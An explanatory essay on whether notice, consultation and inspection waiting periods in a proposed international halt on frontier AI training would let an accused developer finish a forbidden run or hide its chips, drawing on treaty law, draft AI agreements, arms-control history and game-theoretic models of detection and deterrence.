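# Whether notice and consultation periods let an accused AI developer race ahead

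## The duties to notify and consult, and why they might help the accused

Under international law and many treaties, a state that suspects a treaty partner of cheating must often give notice and consult before it acts. Giving notice means announcing its complaint or the measure it plans, and consulting means hearing the other side's answer and looking for a settlement. An international agreement to halt the training of the most capable AI systems would probably carry similar duties. A developer under suspicion could use the waiting time to finish its work or hide its equipment. No AI halt with such waiting periods is in force, so the evidence comes from draft agreements, formal models and the record of arms control.

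The systems in question are frontier AI systems, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as highly capable, general-purpose systems that could have dangerous capabilities. A developer makes one in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the system's internal numbers until it performs well. The run produces these numbers, called model weights, and a large model can have trillions of them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it takes. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models.

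Under a conditional halt, frontier training stops once a stated condition holds, such as a model showing a dangerous capability. Someone has to make a formal finding, called a determination, that the condition holds or that a party has broken the halt. The determination may come from one state or from an international body. Other proposals set an unconditional limit from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a long halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

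### An invented case

Suppose two rival states have agreed to that ban. Their treaty requires a state that suspects a breach to give notice, allow 30 days for an answer, and then consult for another 30 days before taking any measure.

On day 0 a company in one of the two states secretly starts a 90-day training run on 20,000 chips. Each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the cluster does about 8 × 10¹⁸, and the run passes the legal limit in about a day and a half. Nobody outside notices until day 40, when the rival's satellites show the site giving off far more heat than its declared use would explain. On day 47 the rival's analysts conclude that a forbidden run is probably under way, and on day 50 the rival sends its notice and names the site.

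The accused government replies on day 80, the last day allowed, that the chips are serving existing models to customers. The accuser doesn't believe this, and consultations open. On day 90 the training run finishes at roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about sixty times the limit, and engineers copy the weights to three other sites. Over the next two weeks trucks remove half the chips from the building. The accuser is free to act only when the waiting period ends on day 110.

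The breakout time in this case, from the start of the breach to a result that nobody can undo, was 90 days, and detection took 47 of them. If the accuser's best measure needs ten days to take effect, it had to begin by day 80, which is 33 days after discovery and too soon for a 60-day wait. If the satellites had caught the run early enough for the accuser to give notice on day 13, the wait would have ended on day 73, a week before that deadline. So we can't judge whether a notice period is too long without knowing how fast the breach moves and how soon anyone detects it.

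Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a related failure, in which monitors detect a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He writes that such a regime "provides information, not a warning." In the hypothetical case, the warning came early enough to act on, but the notice and consultation periods used up the available time.

### Four periods that people confuse

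"The notice period" of an AI agreement can mean any of four waiting periods, which restrict different parties. The text by Scher and colleagues has provisions on all four.

A state that wants to leave an agreement usually has to announce it in advance and stays bound until the notice period ends, whether or not anyone has been accused of anything. This gives the remaining members time to adjust. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice because a state outside the agreement might start building a large data centre, and the fastest such build so far took about four months. Finke argues that members should be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead of it. Scher and colleagues recommend twelve months because they want the leaver to spend that time giving up or disabling its AI chips.

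A complaint starts the accused's time to answer. Under the Scher text, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify within five days. These deadlines are meant to clear up simple misunderstandings before they cause serious problems.

Inspectors may also have to wait before a state must let them into a suspected site. A few hours let the host shield secrets unrelated to the complaint, but also give it time to remove evidence. Scher and colleagues allow 24 hours, during which other parties may watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it. The 24 hours start only when the agreement's Executive Council calls for the inspection by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so an accused member could presumably delay the start.

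The last duty is to give notice before taking a countermeasure. A countermeasure is a step that would normally break a state's own obligations, but that the law excuses because the other state broke its obligations first. It cannot involve force. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the general rule that the injured state must call on the other to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The rule doesn't specify a number of days, and the Commission accepts that the interval may be short. Scher and colleagues would permit "protective actions" that go well beyond countermeasures, up to sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Their text sets no fixed wait for these either, but outside emergencies it requires milder steps first, such as sanctions.

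The 60 days in the invented case cover both the accused's time to answer and the notice before a countermeasure. An accuser does not have to wait out the twelve-month withdrawal period before acting to stop a cheat.

The International Law Commission reasons that countermeasures are exceptional and can do serious harm, so the target should get some chance to respond to the claim and reconsider its position. A response can show that the accuser misread its evidence. Having to name a site and a violation also makes a pretext easier to expose, because other states can compare the charge with what they know. The chance to reconsider may matter more for AI than for missiles, since companies do most of the training and a government may not know what a company on its territory is running. A few days of private consultation give the government time to find out and stop the run without publicly giving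 way to a rival's threat.

### The argument that waiting helps a cheat

Stated carefully, the worry has four premises.

1. Notice tells the accused that it is under suspicion, and usually where and for what.
2. The accused can still act before the wait ends.
3. Nobody can afterwards take back what it gains by acting.
4. The accuser must hold off until the wait ends.

If all four hold, a cheat does better under a duty of notice than without one.

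The accused developer might do two main things: finish the training run or disperse its compute. The company in the invented case would have finished its run on day 90 even without the letter, so nearly all the harm came from the obligation to wait and little from the letter. A warned developer could also hurry, by adding chips or by stopping early with a weaker but usable model. If the developer instead disperses its compute, moving chips from a known building to several unknown ones, the harm comes from the warning. Shortening the wait from sixty days to five may then not help much, because the developer may be able to truck the chips out on the first night.

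International lawyers know the dispersal problem from banking. A state that expects countermeasures can withdraw its money from the injured state's banks so quickly that notice, in the International Law Commission's words, "might frustrate its own purpose." The Commission's rule therefore lets the injured state take urgent countermeasures before any notification if it needs them to preserve its rights. The Commission gives a temporary asset freeze as one example.

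That exception affects the fourth premise. Whether the accuser holds off depends on what the text requires and whether the accuser would obey it. Scher and colleagues set answering times in hours and days in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. If a frightened government would ignore a long waiting period, the accused has less time than the text suggests, and an honest accused has less protection.

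The third premise is much stronger for weights than for chips, because inspectors can seize any hidden chips they find but can never be sure they have found every copy of a model's weights. For a related reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would afterwards have to control what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. That would require far more intrusive monitoring.

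### Stopping the accused, or releasing the accuser

An accuser can act on a breach in two ways. It can try to stop the accused through sanctions, sabotage or cutting off its access to chips, or it can end its own halt and resume training. People who argue about notice periods often conflate these responses, which need very different amounts of time.

A measure can stop the accused only if it takes effect before the run ends, which means within the 33-day window above. How long that takes depends heavily on the enforcement mechanisms already in place. Finke contrasts ordinary agreements, where a violation leads to sanctions or to the Security Council, with proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Withholding keys might stop a run in hours, but sanctions alone might not stop it within any realistic breakout time, in which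 case the accused could finish even without a notice period.

Release has a different time limit, which depends on the catch-up time, meaning how long a trailing developer needs to reach a leader that has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of response, in which the country that discovers a secret advance restarts its own development. When the trailing country is the one secretly advancing, the paper's response window is the catch-up time minus the delay in putting the response into effect. Suppose the accuser in the invented case stopped with a lead that the accused needs nine months to close, and the accuser needs one month to restart. The response window is then eight months, and detection plus the 60-day wait take up less than half of it.

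Which delay matters depends on the purpose of the halt. If the parties mainly fear falling behind each other, releasing the accuser from the halt protects it, and a wait of some weeks is tolerable. If they fear the model itself, release doesn't help, because it adds another dangerous run to the one already under way. Scher and colleagues regard superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to every party, so their treaty text focuses on stopping such runs. It also keeps a state from withdrawing in order to race, because the state must first give up the chips it would use. An accuser that wanted release would have to rely instead on the rule that a state may suspend a treaty after another party's material breach, which the Commission treats separately from countermeasures.

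### Acting without notice

In a second version of the case, the accused is innocent. The heat on day 40 is real, but it comes from a popular new service running on an old, permitted model. The accuser has no duty to give notice, and on day 50 it sabotages the cooling system and ruins several thousand chips. On day 60 it learns that the chips were running the permitted model.

Mistakes like this can be common even with good instruments. Suppose monitors watch 100 large sites, one of which is cheating, and their method flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest sites. They should expect about 0.9 correct alarms and about 5 false ones, so an alarm is right roughly 15% of the time. The figures are invented, but whenever breaches are rare, most alarms are wrong unless false alarms are rarer still. Daley recalls that in 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake.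 He also points out that the same computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes. Asking the owner is often the easiest way to check an alarm.

A government that takes countermeasures on its own reading of the facts does so "at its peril", in the Commission's phrase, and may have to answer for a wrongful act if it misread them. That liability is little comfort to the owner of the destroyed chips, and it may come too late to save the agreement. The injured state now has a grievance and quite possibly a reason to resume training, so acting hastily on a false accusation could start the race that the halt was meant to prevent.

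The risk of pretext is harder to quantify. A large data centre is a valuable asset of a commercial and military competitor, and a treaty that allows surprise action against data centres gives every party an excuse to act against a rival's. The Commission warns that countermeasures invite abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse; a weak state can't credibly threaten to answer in kind. In Daley's account of the test-ban debates, people used honest technical doubts selectively to support a conclusion they already wanted. A government looking for a reason to hit a rival's industry could use a thermal image the same way. Scher and colleagues respond with an express ban on using protective actions for territorial gain, regime change or wider military aims, a public statement of reasons, and a review by the council. But the statement may be delayed until security permits, and the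 review comes after the action, so neither replaces a chance for the accused to answer beforehand.

Fear of surprise action also gives honest states good reason to scatter their chips in advance and keep the locations secret. This makes their compliance harder to check and gives their rivals more reason to suspect them.

Diplomats faced this dilemma in 1913 and 1914, when the American Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan negotiated a series of treaties that sent disputes to a commission of inquiry for up to a year. The parties agreed "not to declare war or begin hostilities" until the commission had reported, according to the wording in *Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties*, a 1915 article. Because a state could spend the year arming, the first five treaties also barred both sides from enlarging their military or naval programmes during the inquiry, unless a third power threatened them.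 Most of the later Bryan treaties dropped this clause. In an AI halt, the equivalent would be an interim freeze, under which the disputed activity stops when the accusation arrives and does not resume while the parties talk. This prevents the accused from continuing the activity during the talks without shortening its time to answer.

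## What treaties and draft AI agreements say about waiting

Waiting periods in treaties run from a few hours to a year. Most of the long ones apply to a state that wants to withdraw from the treaty. A state that accuses another usually faces a short wait, or one with no fixed length. But general treaty law also has a three-month rule, which could easily outlast a training run.

That rule comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the basic rules for how treaties begin, operate and end. The table lists it alongside arms control treaties and two draft AI agreements that no state has signed. One draft is the November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues. The other is an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two drafts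 share much of their wording.

| Clause | Length | What starts the period | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 65 | At least three months | Other parties receive notice of a plan to suspend or end the treaty | Special urgency |
| Vienna Convention, Article 56 | At least twelve months | Notice of withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit clause | None |
| Articles on state responsibility, Article 52 | No fixed length | Decision to take countermeasures | Urgent measures to preserve the injured state's rights |
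| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | Three months | Notice of withdrawal | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | 90 days | Notice of withdrawal | None |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article XVI | One year | Notice of withdrawal | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX (clarification) | Ten days | Request for clarification | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Up to 108 hours before access | Inspectors' arrival in the country | Three quarters of the council can stop it beforehand |
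| Scher and colleagues, Article XI | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to clarify | Notice of a concern | None |
| Scher and colleagues, Article X | 24 hours before access | Executive Council calls for an inspection | None |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | No fixed length, but milder measures first | Credible evidence of a breach | Emergencies and time-sensitive situations |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XV | Twelve months | Notice of withdrawal | None |
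| If Anyone Builds It, Article IV | 30 days, then silence means approval | Report of a planned training run | The agency can extend the period |

### Suspending the treaty or taking countermeasures

An accuser that wants release from the halt would have to suspend the treaty through the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months after they receive the notice, except in cases of "special urgency". If nobody has objected by then, it may go ahead.

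The accused government would almost certainly object. The parties must then look for a settlement through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. A party may start formal conciliation under Article 66 only after twelve months without a settlement, and the conciliators' report is not binding in a dispute about a breach.

In the invented case above, an accuser that gave notice on day 50 would reach the end of the three months around day 140, some fifty days after the training run finished. That would be too late to stop the run, but it might be soon enough to release the accuser, which had eight months to respond. If the accused objected and the accuser felt obliged to complete twelve months of talks, the release would also come too late.

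The Vienna Convention does not define special urgency. A dangerous training run due to finish within weeks seems a strong candidate, but the accused could contest that too. The exception only shortens the three-month period, and the parties would still have to seek a settlement if one of them objected. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so in a treaty with China, the three-month rule would bind the United States only as far as it reflects customary law.

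Drafters can avoid most of this by writing their own rules. The convention has at least thirteen articles on ending or leaving treaties, as Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), and they apply when states haven't negotiated rules for the treaty in question. So even if an AI agreement said nothing about exit, a member would have to give twelve months' notice under Article 56, and could leave only if the parties had meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it.

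An accuser that wants to stop the accused would turn instead to countermeasures, which the law allows sooner. Article 52 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires the accuser to demand compliance, give notice and offer talks, but it can send the demand and the notice on the same day. If the two governments have already been arguing about the site for weeks, the accuser has in effect made its demand and needn't repeat it.

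The exception for urgent measures excuses the accuser from announcing its decision and offering talks, but not from demanding compliance. The accuser must still tell the accused that it objects to its conduct, though it can keep its planned response secret. That secrecy protects an asset freeze but does little against a developer that moves its chips as soon as it knows it is under suspicion. There is no minimum interval, however, so the accuser could presumably make its demand and act on the same day.

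Article 52 also lets the accused stop countermeasures if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. A developer's government therefore gets no protection from filing a lawsuit while the training run continues, or from proposing a tribunal that doesn't yet exist. It also loses the protection if it stalls the proceedings. Political bodies such as the Security Council don't count as tribunals. The Executive Council in the text by Scher and colleagues would start with two rival governments as its only members, so it looks much more like a political body than a court, and asking it for a ruling would probably not stop the accuser from taking countermeasures.

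### Notice before leaving

Arms control treaties let members withdraw after a fairly short wait. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have put the country's supreme interests at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required six months. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

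Longer notice periods are common in international agreements generally. Koremenos and Nau examined 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), and Finke places the four months he proposes for AI at the 28th percentile of their notice periods. Roughly 60 of the 86 therefore require at least four months, and the notice periods in the nuclear and chemical treaties are relatively short. Presumably governments are less willing to bind themselves when their own security is at stake.

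Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of a larger sample of agreements had withdrawal clauses, which let members leave. Escape clauses, which let a state set an obligation aside without leaving, appeared in 19% of the agreements. Only thirteen agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

Researchers usually say that states want a long notice period because it protects them from opportunists. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), the right to leave makes joining less risky, and a long wait makes it harder for other states to quit suddenly for their own gain. Koremenos likewise treats the notice period as one of the details that keep states from abusing their right to leave.

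Long notice may be unsafe in some parts of an AI halt. The argument that it is safe depends on the state giving notice being the possible opportunist and continuing to comply while it waits. When an accuser must give notice before it responds to a breach, the possible cheat is the state receiving the notice, and it may already have stopped complying. The 86 agreements are decent evidence of how long governments will agree to stay bound by a treaty after they decide to leave, but poor evidence of how long a government would hold back while a rival trained a forbidden model.

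### The chemical weapons timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the case of an accused AI developer because it sets deadlines for answering a suspicion and for opening a site. A member asked for clarification must answer as soon as possible, and within ten days.

A member can also demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their landing and let them in within 108 hours of their landing. With the minimum notice, a host could keep the inspectors out for five days after learning which site they wanted to see. Within 12 hours of their landing, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

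A developer could do a lot at a data centre in five days. Guards watching the exits would catch trucks full of chips, but they wouldn't notice the developer sending a model's weights out over a network cable.

The convention is much stricter about attempts to block an inspection. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the executive council's members vote to cancel it within 12 hours of the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

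### From suspicion to force in the Scher draft

Articles X to XII of the text by Scher and colleagues cover a dispute from the first suspicion to the use of force. The suspicion would come from members' own intelligence services or from whistleblowers, to whom members must offer asylum. A member with a concern notifies the accused and simultaneously informs the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body. The 36-hour and five-day deadlines then start.

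The five-day period is based on the ten-day rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was cut "given how quickly digital developments can propagate." The paper adds that even five days may be too long, but it gives no calculation for the figure, which is best read as a guess in the right direction. The period would work well enough in the invented case, where notice on day 50 and an answer by day 55 would leave 25 days before the accuser's last useful moment to act.

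If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council shares what it knows. It can also have the technical body compile documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a remedy. The agreement sets no deadline for these steps or for the council's ruling on whether anyone broke it, although it gives the accused 36 hours to confirm that a letter has arrived.

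The accuser can also ask for a challenge inspection, which has a 24-hour limit for opening the site. That is much shorter than any limit in the chemical weapons timetable. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, which could cause delay, although the technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved names ready. A country does not have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

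The council's consensus rule can block an inspection, not just delay it. It covers all "proactive" decisions, a proposal without consensus fails, and no rule makes an accused member abstain. If China suspected an American site, the United States could block the inspection, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the chemical weapons ones, but those go ahead when the council can't agree.

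An accused council member could probably block the determination as well. The draft doesn't define "proactive", but the term seems to cover a formal finding that a member broke the agreement, followed by penalties. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. Such an order is the closest thing in the draft to an interim freeze.

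The authors accept this because they think the United States and China would not join on other terms. They partly compensate by having both countries run their own verification efforts, with a right to everything the technical body learns. Monitors would also work continuously in the declared data centres, so a challenge inspection would matter mainly for hidden sites. If the technical body can't verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, without any accusation or waiting period. This rule would do more against a fast cheat at a declared site than any of the dispute deadlines, provided that no council member vetoes it.

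An accuser whom the council has blocked can still act under Article XII, which lets any member take protective actions on "credible evidence" of a breach. The member needs no council ruling, and the text doesn't require it to wait for the five-day answer. It must try milder measures first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a phrase that the draft also leaves undefined. A forbidden training run already under way would nearly always qualify, so the requirement to try milder measures would rarely apply in the cases that people worry about.

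The acting member must issue a public statement naming the targets and the conditions under which the action will stop. The council's later review is a weak check on its own members, because a finding against one of them would presumably need that member's consent, just as an inspection would.

In a dispute between the two leading powers, a long compulsory wait is hardly a concern under this draft, because the accuser can act almost at once. But the accuser has no dependable way to find out beforehand whether its accusation is right.

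### When silence means approval

The earlier draft, in *If Anyone Builds It*, has the same 36-hour, five-day and 24-hour deadlines but gives no single country a veto over inspections. A majority of a fifteen-member council, with the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, can order one. This draft also sets no deadline for ruling on a dispute. For changes to the technical rules, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes, a procedure that would also work well for disputes.

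The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* is much looser about training runs below the ban's threshold. Its Article IV has states report any planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency. If the agency hasn't responded after 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the period as often as it wants by giving notice, and the state can appeal against excessive delay. Scher and colleagues dropped this rule and instead require American and Chinese inspectors to be at the site and give written approval before a run of this size can start.

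If the agency doesn't answer an application, perhaps because it is overloaded or deadlocked, the book draft lets the run go ahead, while the later draft keeps it blocked. The 30-day rule doesn't legalise a run above the limit or deal with accusations, but the same choice comes up when a consultation period runs out. Suppose two treaties each give the parties 30 days to talk. Under the first, a suspected run may continue unless the council condemns it, while under the second it must stop unless the council clears it. The accused has reason to stall only under the first.

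The book draft also discourages dispersal by requiring the owner of AI chips to announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead and give the agency a chance to watch. A developer that moved its chips out overnight after an accusation would commit a second breach, probably one easier to see than the training. However, the owner need only report emergency transfers made for safety or security as soon as practicable. A government that feared an air strike on its data centre could plausibly invoke this exception.

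### Deadlines that governments ignored

Treaty texts are good evidence of what governments will sign but weaker evidence of what happens once a dispute begins. States have sometimes ignored notice periods they had agreed to. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States and several European countries immediately suspended the landing rights of the Soviet and Polish airlines, disregarding the suspension procedures in their air treaties.

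Britain did much the same in 1998, during the Kosovo crisis. Its air agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, and the British government at first meant to comply. It then stopped the flights at once, arguing that President Milošević's human rights record meant his government had forfeited the right to insist on the twelve months. Yugoslavia protested that this was unlawful. Both disputes were about airline routes. A government that believed a rival was weeks away from a dangerous AI system would have a far stronger motive to skip the wait, but it would also have more to fear from retaliation, since neither Poland nor Yugoslavia could do much to the countries that acted against them.

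Disputes can also take far longer than the written deadlines. Governments usually negotiate at length before they consider countermeasures, and no treaty deadline applies during that time. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a deadline for an accused state to reply, but the reply may be a flat denial, and the argument that follows has no time limit. The chemical weapons timetable, the most detailed of all, is largely untested. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a state with something to hide would let inspectors in within 108 hours.

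## What formal models say about delay and the incentive to cheat

Few disputes have run through these deadlines, so much of the reasoning about delay comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Negotiators can use a model to see which quantities matter and how a longer wait trades off against the others. They can't use it to determine how long a notice period should be, because the model's author has to supply the stakes.

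### Why a promise to stop later is hard to believe

War is destructive, so when two states know each other's strength, there is always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose one state is stronger today but expects its rival to overtake it. The rival would willingly make concessions to keep the peace, but it would have to make most of them later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. The declining state foresees that the rival will then have no reason to keep its promise, so it may fight while it can still win, even though neither side has misjudged the other.

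Bargaining breaks down, in Powell's general condition, when power shifts by more in a single round than the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains after setting aside what each side could secure by fighting. In the simplest case, let s be the rise in the rival's chance of winning a war and c the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. Patient states then fight if

s(1 − c) > c.

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Powell derives the same kind of condition for surprise attacks. A state that talks instead of striking shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first.

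A consultation period resembles both cases. The accused offers to stop once the talks have cleared things up, but if its training run finishes during the talks, it will have little reason to honour the offer. The waiting period also sets the minimum length of a round. If the accuser can't act for 60 days, everything the accused gains in that time counts as one step, and a shift that would be tolerable week by week may be too large all at once. A long wait therefore also gives the accuser a motive to skip the notice and act immediately. An interim freeze would help by shrinking the shift during the talks.

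### Detection that comes too late

Inspection games describe a contest between an inspector with limited resources and an operator who may break the rules. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) develops them for treaty verification and treats the timeliness of inspections as one of its basic concepts. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) covers a class of these games with a "critical time". The inspector wins if the violation is found within that time, but a violator found out later gains as much as one who is never caught.

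Their basic rule for deterrence is short enough to derive. Divide the year into L periods, each as long as the critical time, and let the inspector visit at the end of k of them, chosen so that the operator can't predict which. An inspection misses a violation with probability β. The violator gains d if nobody catches it in time and loses b if somebody does, while an honest operator gets zero. The chance of timely detection is (1 − β)k/L, so cheating is worth

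d − (b + d)(1 − β)k/L

on average. This is negative, and the operator stays honest, when

k/L > 1 / [(1 − β)(1 + b/d)].

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the rule to a night watchman. A burglary takes 15 minutes and the shift lasts 12 hours, so the shift has 48 periods. If a caught burglar loses three times what a successful one gains, and the watchman never misses a burglar when he inspects, the watchman must inspect in a quarter of the periods, which is 12 rounds a night, or one an hour.

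The same arithmetic shows how many more inspections a notice period would require, although neither book discusses one. In the invented case from the start, the training run took 90 days and the accuser's measure needed ten days to work. With no waiting period, the accuser has to discover the run by day 80. A 60-day wait cuts this critical time to 20 days. With the watchman's stakes, inspectors would have to visit once every 320 days on average without the wait and once every 80 days with it, so the wait quadruples the inspections needed. A five-day wait would require about 7% more inspections, and with an 80-day wait no inspection rate would deter cheating.

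This calculation applies when the accuser wants to stop the run. It overstates the harm of waiting if punishment would still hurt a violator discovered after the deadline, as sanctions on a government would.

### Openness that threatens security

If slow responses require better detection, the parties may need more intrusive monitoring, which states often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this refusal with a model in which one state might arm and another watches it. More openness makes the watcher more likely to notice arming, but it also exposes things that would help the watcher in a conflict, such as the weak points of a base. A deal works only if some level of openness is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough that the watcher isn't tempted to exploit what it learns.

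One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its government feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Inspecting an AI data centre could create a similar problem, since the same chips may serve military customers and the building may hold model weights worth stealing. Coe and Vaynman include the amount of notice inspectors give among the terms states could bargain over when setting the level of openness. Abolishing notice would improve detection, but it could also make the whole agreement unacceptable to the inspected state.

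They also find that if monitoring reveals no militarily useful information, a deal is always possible, even when one side can arm quickly and the other can only respond slowly. This seems to make slow responses harmless. The slower side would have been just as slow without a deal, so a deal with near-perfect monitoring leaves it no worse off and saves both sides the cost of an arms race.

The result is a reason to tolerate delays from technology or bureaucracy, which would exist anyway, but it doesn't extend to notice periods. A 60-day waiting requirement exists only because of the agreement, so it makes the accuser slower to respond than it would be without the agreement. In an AI halt, the accuser has also stopped its own programme, so it loses ground for as long as it waits.

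### How long a leader can stay stopped

Gan models the ground that the accuser loses. A leader and a follower have both halted, and the follower secretly resumes. Let D be the detection delay, ℓ the implementation delay (the time from the finding to the restart) and T the catch-up time. The leader is still ahead when it restarts if

D + ℓ < T.

If less than D + ℓ remains of the agreed pause, the leader restarts when the pause ends, and the remaining time replaces D + ℓ.

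To find T, Gan starts with a simple version in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed.

1. The follower closes the capability gap G in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount a each month. Diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. The gap therefore shrinks by a + δG a month.
2. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, it is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ after t months.
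3. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The symbol u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research as sources of its progress at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much.

In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both figures are judgments, not measurements, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13, which means that the follower's own research closes about 3.4% of the original gap each month and diffusion closes about 13% of what is left. At first the two together close nearly 17% of the gap a month, a rate that would close it in six months. But diffusion slows as there is less left to copy, so 31% of the gap remains after six months and takes another six months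 to close. A leader can therefore stay stopped for longer than its nominal lead suggests before the follower catches up.

### Why the time runs down

In the full version of the model, the follower's research speeds up as its models improve and its stock of chips grows. (This changes the fitted value of δ to 0.106.) Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the halt, because the agreement stops training but not data centre construction. Compute has diminishing returns in the model, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

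A follower that starts cheating after a year of honest compliance therefore has the same models as on the first day but twice the research capacity, so it would catch the stopped leader in 8.61 months instead of 12. After two years, it would have four times the capacity and need 5.74 months, though the visible gap between the two countries would still be the same.

Catch-up time falls more slowly than research capacity grows because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, which doesn't depend on its chips. If the follower relied on its own research, its catch-up time would fall to 28% of the starting value after two years, compared with 48% in the main case.

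A fixed response standard that is safe when the parties sign can thus be unsafe a year later. In Gan's example, a leader that takes ten months to detect a breach finds it soon enough if the breach begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins in month 12. A notice period that the treaty sets as a fixed number of days has the same problem.

### What deters a cheat, and what the parties will pay

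Even if other countries can respond in time, a country may still cheat in the hope of not being caught. Gan assigns each country the following payoffs, in arbitrary units.

| Outcome for the country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the halt | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the halt while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month once a breach has begun. If w is the response window, here catch-up time minus implementation delay, the chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that is caught ends up in a race and gets 1.0. One that isn't gets 3.2. For compliance to be at least as good as this gamble, monitoring has to satisfy the *deterrence condition*:

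m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

The symbol ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. The window is in the denominator, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

The *participation condition* sets an upper limit. Each country gains 1.5 from a halt compared with a race, and it won't spend more than that on monitoring. If η is the cost of one unit of m, then

m ≤ 1.5/η.

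Gan sets η at 27, so the two countries will pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month. Monitoring they will pay for can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries.

### What a month of notice costs

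Gan's paper doesn't mention notice periods. Its implementation delay is the time a country needs to restart, so counting a notice period as part of that delay extends the model. The extension seems natural for an accuser that wants release from the halt, because the accuser must stay stopped during the notice period just as it must while its engineers prepare to restart.

| Implementation delay | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which the halt can be supported | The same, if monitoring costs half as much |
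|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| One month | 7.89 months | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| Two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 | 25.4 |

Each month of delay shortens the agreement's supportable period by about four months. Catch-up time falls by roughly a quarter of a month for every month the pause lasts, so when a delay raises the threshold by one month, catch-up time reaches it about four months sooner. The 60-day wait in the invented case would cut the supportable period from 18.9 months to about 10.9. If the accuser also needs a month to restart, as in that case, the total delay is three months and the supportable period ends at around month 7. The five-day answering time in the draft by Scher and colleagues would shorten the period by about three weeks.

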